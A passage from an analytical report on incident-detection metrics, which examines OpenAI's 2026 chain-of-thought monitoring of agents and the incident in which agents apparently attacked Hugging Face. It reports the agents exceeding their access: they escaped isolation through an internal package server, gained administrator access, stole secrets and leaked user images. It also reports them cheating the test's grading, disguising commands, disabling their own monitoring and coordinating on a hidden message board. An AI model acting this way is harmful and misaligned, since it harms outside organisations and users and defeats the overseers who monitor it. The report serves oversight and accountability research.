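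Companies can also keep the figures out of pay and rankings. Chismon accepts that a manager may want to track ticket numbers from week to week, but advises against reporting them to anyone outside the team, and perhaps even to the analysts. This follows from Holmström and Milgrom's model, since an analyst with no bonus for speed has no financial reason to work less carefully. The drawback is that pressure sometimes works, and English hospitals might not have shortened their waits if the government had only asked them to monitor waiting times.

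A bonus makes more sense for results on planted incidents, where a miss counts against the team as much as a slow response does. The testers would still have to keep changing the incidents, because the bonus would also give the team a reason to learn the test.

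## What the record of AI agent incidents shows

In March 2026 OpenAI published figures on how it monitors the coding agents its staff use. Four months later, other OpenAI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The March figures were good, but they were no guide to how long OpenAI would take to notice the attack, mainly because they covered different agents.

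The monitor ran on GPT-5.4 Thinking, then one of OpenAI's most powerful models. It read each agent's commands and its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. It covered 99.9% of internal coding traffic, and OpenAI sent the more serious cases to a person within 30 minutes. According to IT Brief UK, the monitor read tens of millions of trajectories in five months and raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, many of which came from OpenAI's own tests. No real conversation reached the highest level, which is for rare behaviour such as coherent scheming.

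A thousand alerts in five months is about seven a day, which is few enough for people to read properly but also limits how many cases the monitor can have caught. Suppose it checked 20 million trajectories, and agents did something moderately serious in one out of every 5,000. That would be 4,000 cases, and 1,000 alerts could cover at most a quarter of them. Missing the rest would not change the 30-minute review time, because people review only the cases that the monitor flags.

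### Agreement with employees' reports

The monitor also flagged every case that employees had reported, plus others they hadn't. By the capture-recapture formula described earlier, this would mean the monitor had missed nothing.

But the formula assumes that the monitor and the staff detect incidents independently, which is unlikely here. Employees report what surprises them on their own screens, such as an agent deleting a folder, and a monitor would easily detect that too. The monitor and the staff could report exactly the same incidents and both miss the same subtle ones.

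The number of reports also matters. Even with independent sources, catching 20 out of 20 reported cases shows only that recall is probably above 86%. Catching 200 out of 200 would raise that lower bound to 98.5%.

After OpenAI announced the results, an online commenter objected that employee reports were a low bar and asked how OpenAI had tested the monitor against attacks designed to evade it. Without such tests, the commenter argued, "rare" or "never" might mean only that nobody had tried hard enough. The OpenAI researcher who shared the results replied that a model would first have to come up with such an attack. The researcher expected monitors to catch models planning one, because their reasoning is currently easy to read and they seem unable to control it. The researcher also said that deliberately attacking the monitor was a high priority.

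That is a reasonable answer about deliberate evasion, and the attack on Hugging Face partly supports it. OpenAI's technical report on the attack describes the agents as "highly explicit" in their reasoning about attempts to deceive the software that graded them. But the answer doesn't address the lack of independence, because a monitor can also miss harm that no agent tried to hide. Planted incidents, including some that agents tried to hide and some that they didn't, would have been a better test than employees' reports.

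### How the attack unfolded

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone and without internet access. All of them could reach Artifactory, a server inside OpenAI that supplied software packages, and they discovered that they could leave each other messages on it and exploit it to fetch web pages.

OpenAI let two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from the safety group Redwood Research spend six days at its offices investigating what the agents did. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents mostly wanted to find out how the test was scored so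 that they could cheat on it. Of the 898 tasks, the 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved made up 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board.

Wijk and colleagues confirm when the attack happened, but they did not examine OpenAI's own investigation or check its technical report. The dates on which OpenAI noticed anything therefore come from OpenAI alone:

| Date | What somebody noticed | What followed |
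|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet | The leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the board |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged agents scanning the network, and responders traced this to ExploitGym | On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop |
| 5 July | Responders investigating an outage found that agents had taken over Artifactory | OpenAI rebuilt the server and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July |
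| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that somebody had broken in | OpenAI got in touch the next day, as a customer worried about its own data |
| 19 July | The security tool flagged unusual activity involving Artifactory accounts | Responders began stopping the test runs that day |
| 20 July | OpenAI and Hugging Face compared stolen credentials | OpenAI realised that its agents were probably responsible |

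Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several of these as signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. The one on 27 June is the hardest to excuse. By then, responders had worked out that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a way into the rest of the network. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the message board and its significance were not apparent to the leaders in charge on 5 July, eight days later, so the responders' knowledge had not reached the people who needed it.

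Finally, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere, and asked Hugging Face, the victim, to cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them, and had come across the name of OpenAI's server in its own investigation (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). The incident would be hard to classify in Mandiant's terms, as either discovered by OpenAI itself or reported to it from outside, because OpenAI needed both its own alert and Hugging Face's evidence.

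### How long detection took

The time to detect depends almost entirely on which event counts as the onset. OpenAI's security tool raised its alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July. Measured back from there:

| Event that counts as the onset | Date and time (UTC) | Time until the alert on 19 July |
|---|---|---|
| An agent first writes a file of its own to Artifactory | 20 April, 07:59 | 90 days |
| First post on a message board | 12 May, 17:06 | 68 days |
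| Agents first reach outside websites through Artifactory | 26 May, 18:24 | 54 days |
| Agents gain administrator access to Artifactory | 26 June, 20:15 | 23 days |
| Agents get back onto the internet after the rebuild | 8 July, 00:06 | 11.5 days |
| Agents take the first secrets from Hugging Face's servers | 11 July, 04:38 | 8.3 days |

A security team would have recorded a different figure from any of these on the day. The alert concerned unusual account activity inside OpenAI, which nobody had yet connected to Hugging Face. Someone filling in an incident form would have measured the time from that activity to the alert, probably a few minutes, and this would have been an accurate time to detect for the incident described on the form.

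For the attack on Hugging Face, the fairest figure for OpenAI's detection time is about nine days, from the first theft of secrets on 11 July until OpenAI realised on 20 July that its agents were probably involved. Hugging Face detected the break-in in less than six days, since it announced it on 16 July.

The choice is harder still because a team saw agents reaching the internet in late May, at about the time they first did so. If that sighting counts as the organisation becoming aware, the time to detect was close to zero and the time to contain was 54 days. If awareness began only with the July alert, the time to detect was 54 days and the time to contain was less than six hours. The total is the same, as in the invented example of the deleted customer records, but the first reading suggests a company that sees what its agents do and doesn't act, while the second suggests one that can't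 see what they do. For the early signals, the first reading is closer to the truth.

The intervals before the theft suggest that OpenAI didn't need to be especially fast. The first theft from Hugging Face came two weeks after the network-scanning alert and more than three days after the agents got back onto the internet. In Schwartau's terms, protection time was long enough for a slow team to respond in time. Once the agents could run commands on one Hugging Face server, though, they gained administrator-level access across several groups of servers in less than 13 hours. OpenAI could have acted on the June alert a day late and still been in time, but by the July alert even an instant response was too late for Hugging Face.

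The containment time is odd for the same reason. It would be negative, because the attack had largely stopped by the end of 13 July, six days before the alert. OpenAI can't take credit for the attack stopping. Many of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July, and Wijk and colleagues don't know why so many stopped at once.

The earlier repair in July would have scored well on containment time. Responders opened a security incident at 19:50 on 5 July and brought a rebuilt server online at 01:16 the next morning, about five and a half hours later. Within 47 hours, agents were using the new server to reach the internet. OpenAI had closed the route that the agents had used to become administrators, but the agents found another way to get online.

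### What happened after the alert

The agents were still active inside OpenAI on 19 July, so the response that day mattered. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, 5 hours 34 minutes after the alert. In the meantime, at 14:43, agents used stolen credentials to read 956 secrets, such as passwords and keys. These included credentials for the sensors of the security tool that had raised the alert. By 15:59 the agents had full control of one of the underlying machines, and at 16:48 an agent created an administrator account.

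OpenAI could report 5 hours 34 minutes as its time to contain, but stopping the runs did not remove everything the agents had set up. Responders deleted the administrator account at 00:55 the next morning, 12 hours 52 minutes after the alert. By 23 July staff had reported that every workload using the responsible family of models was shut down, but on 29 July the company found another version of the model still running and stopped it. If containment means the agents can do no further harm, it arguably took ten days.

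The records used to calculate these times may also be unreliable. In about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated, an agent had disguised one command as another, although always on a small scale. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Both statements could be true if the logs accurately record a command that did something else. Either way, an investigator looking for the first harmful step in a trajectory cannot assume that each step did what it appears to have done.

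### Whether the new monitoring would have been fast enough

The March monitor could not have caught any of this. OpenAI acknowledges that its monitoring had concentrated on internal coding rather than research work such as training and testing models, and the attack came from a test. A company can honestly report 99.9% coverage of one kind of work while covering very little of a riskier kind. METR estimated that before OpenAI expanded its monitoring, the monitoring covered 75% to 94% of one broad class of internal traffic.

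OpenAI now also runs chain-of-thought monitoring on the training and testing of its frontier models, and aims to cover every workload in which a model has access to tools. OpenAI says the new system would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

The claim is plausible, but the test behind it favours the monitor. OpenAI used what it learned from the investigation to improve the monitor's recall for this kind of behaviour, so testing it on the same incident shows little about how well it would detect new ones. StepShield held back some incident patterns to avoid this problem. OpenAI's technical report also gives no false-positive rate, so readers can't tell how many harmless runs would have set off the same page.

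On 27 June the responders received the alert, investigated it and let the run continue. The most valuable change may therefore be a new rule that makes pausing, rather than continuing, the default response to an alert. When the monitor pages the safety, security and research teams, they have 30 minutes to establish that the alert is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

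OpenAI has also set a goal of notifying staff within 30 minutes of the monitor flagging something worrying. If both limits had applied to the alert on 19 July and staff had met them, the agents would have stopped by 13:03, an hour and 40 minutes before they read the 956 secrets. That is a good argument for the limits, but the notification clock has the same weakness as the legal ones, because it starts only when the monitor flags something.

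The rule will also interrupt a lot of research if the monitor raises many false alarms, because work stops whenever staff can't resolve one within half an hour. Teams that keep losing work this way may get used to declaring unresolved alerts false just before the half hour is up. An outside audit of dismissed alerts would reveal this.

### What OpenAI found when it looked back

The investigation also found events from long before the attack. The file from 20 April is the earliest case OpenAI knows of in which an agent wrote something of its own to Artifactory. If nobody noticed it before the investigation began, it went undiscovered for between 90 and 128 days. The upper figure counts to 26 August, when OpenAI published its report.

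OpenAI then widened the search to other agents and outside organisations. By mid-September the review had found roughly two dozen incidents. It was still unfinished later that month, when *OpenAI works to understand full scope of agent activity* (Seetharaman, Satter and Horwitz, 2026) reported that agents had leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users. OpenAI declined to say when the agents had posted the images, so outsiders cannot calculate how long the leak went unnoticed. *OpenAI's rogue agents leaked 53 user images and hit US agency sites* (Constantin, 2026) adds that agents had read US census data using publicly exposed keys and reposted data from the US financial regulator. OpenAI paused training and said that the review would take months.

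By the start of October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to a Reuters report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026). That is several times the number of incidents OpenAI had counted two weeks earlier. New discoveries could explain part of the difference, but one incident can also affect many organisations. The average detection time per incident could therefore be very different from the average per affected organisation.

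Anthropic, Google and Meta have reported similar discoveries. The delay was two hours for the Meta agent described earlier, which exposed user and company data.

OpenAI's review is unlikely to find everything because there is so much data to examine. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Alerts Over 100 Organisations About Unauthorised AI Agent Activity* (2026) reports that OpenAI is reviewing roughly 50 petabytes, or 50 million gigabytes. Wijk and colleagues had only about 1,300 transcripts, but these were so long that the researchers had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They estimate that they used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI supplied free. Their data was also missing a small share of the relevant activity.

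A search that relies on AI monitors can also miss incidents. OpenAI has tuned its monitors to the behaviour it saw in July, so the review should be good at finding more agents that leave each other messages or search for passwords. It may be much worse at finding kinds of harm that nobody at OpenAI has thought of.

### How late finds change earlier figures

Suppose a company reports that it has handled 100 serious agent incidents and that a person was reviewing each one within 30 minutes of its onset. A look-back review then finds another 24 from the same period, which went unnoticed for 60 days on average. The mean time to detect rises from 30 minutes to

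(100 × 0.02 + 24 × 60) / 124 ≈ 11.6 days

The median stays at 30 minutes or less, so a company that reports medians could keep publishing the same figure. The share of known incidents that it detected within 30 minutes falls from 100% to 81%, which describes the change better than either average.

OpenAI's March figures covered coding agents, whereas the attack on Hugging Face and the events that led up to it came from training and testing. The late discoveries therefore don't prove the figures wrong, but they do undermine any reading of them as a description of how well OpenAI oversaw its agents in general. A reader in March could easily have understood 99.9% coverage and a 30-minute review that way.

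A missed incident can even improve the figures at first. If OpenAI had compiled its April to June detection times on 30 June, the alert about network scanning would probably have counted as a quick detection and a closed case. The tool raised it within 28 hours of the agents gaining administrator access, and people investigated and decided that no action was necessary. By late August, the same events were part of the most serious agent incident that OpenAI has disclosed.

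The figures for spring 2026 are still provisional because the review is looking for incidents that began then. To compare that spring fairly with the following autumn, OpenAI would have to allow the same time for late discoveries and search both periods equally hard. It has searched its older records with better monitors than it had when the agents were running. If it searches the autumn's records less thoroughly, the autumn will look safer than it was.

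### What OpenAI discloses

Companies know about some incidents that are missing from the public record. In early September, researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had made about 17,000 posts on DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous ten years. The researchers rebuilt the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). OpenAI admitted the next day that it had not disclosed the episode. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's leaders had known about it for weeks.

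OpenAI had detected the wiki incident but hadn't mentioned it, so to the public it looked as if the company had missed it. The legal reporting deadlines described earlier may not have helped. The Next Web points out that the EU code of practice sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, and that a wiki full of agents' messages doesn't clearly fit either category.

OpenAI published its promised rules, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, on 16 September. The framework is a voluntary commitment to track, investigate and disclose cases in which OpenAI's models behave in ways it did not intend. It sets out which examples the company will report, how the process works and what each report will include. OpenAI also released six reports about behaviour from the previous six months. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, report that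 the company was also introducing a new process for staff to raise safety issues internally.

This is an improvement on learning about incidents from outside researchers. Wiki posts that fall outside the legal definitions could still qualify as misalignment, for example. But a collection of individual reports can't show how quickly OpenAI usually notices problems, because the company decides which cases to include. Readers can't tell whether six reports from six months cover every incident or only those the company thought worth writing up.

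Individual reports would still be useful for studying speed if each one gave the dates when the behaviour began, when somebody noticed it and when it stopped. Newer disclosures have been uneven on this. *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, 2026) describes two cases, which OpenAI disclosed in October, of agents weakening the company's own monitoring. It gives 3 October as the date of the first case and 6 October as the date when OpenAI discovered the second. Readers can't work out a detection time for either case, because the first has no discovery date and the second has no onset date. The technical report on Hugging Face is a much better model. It lists events to the minute, in enough detail for readers to disagree with OpenAI about when the company should have known.
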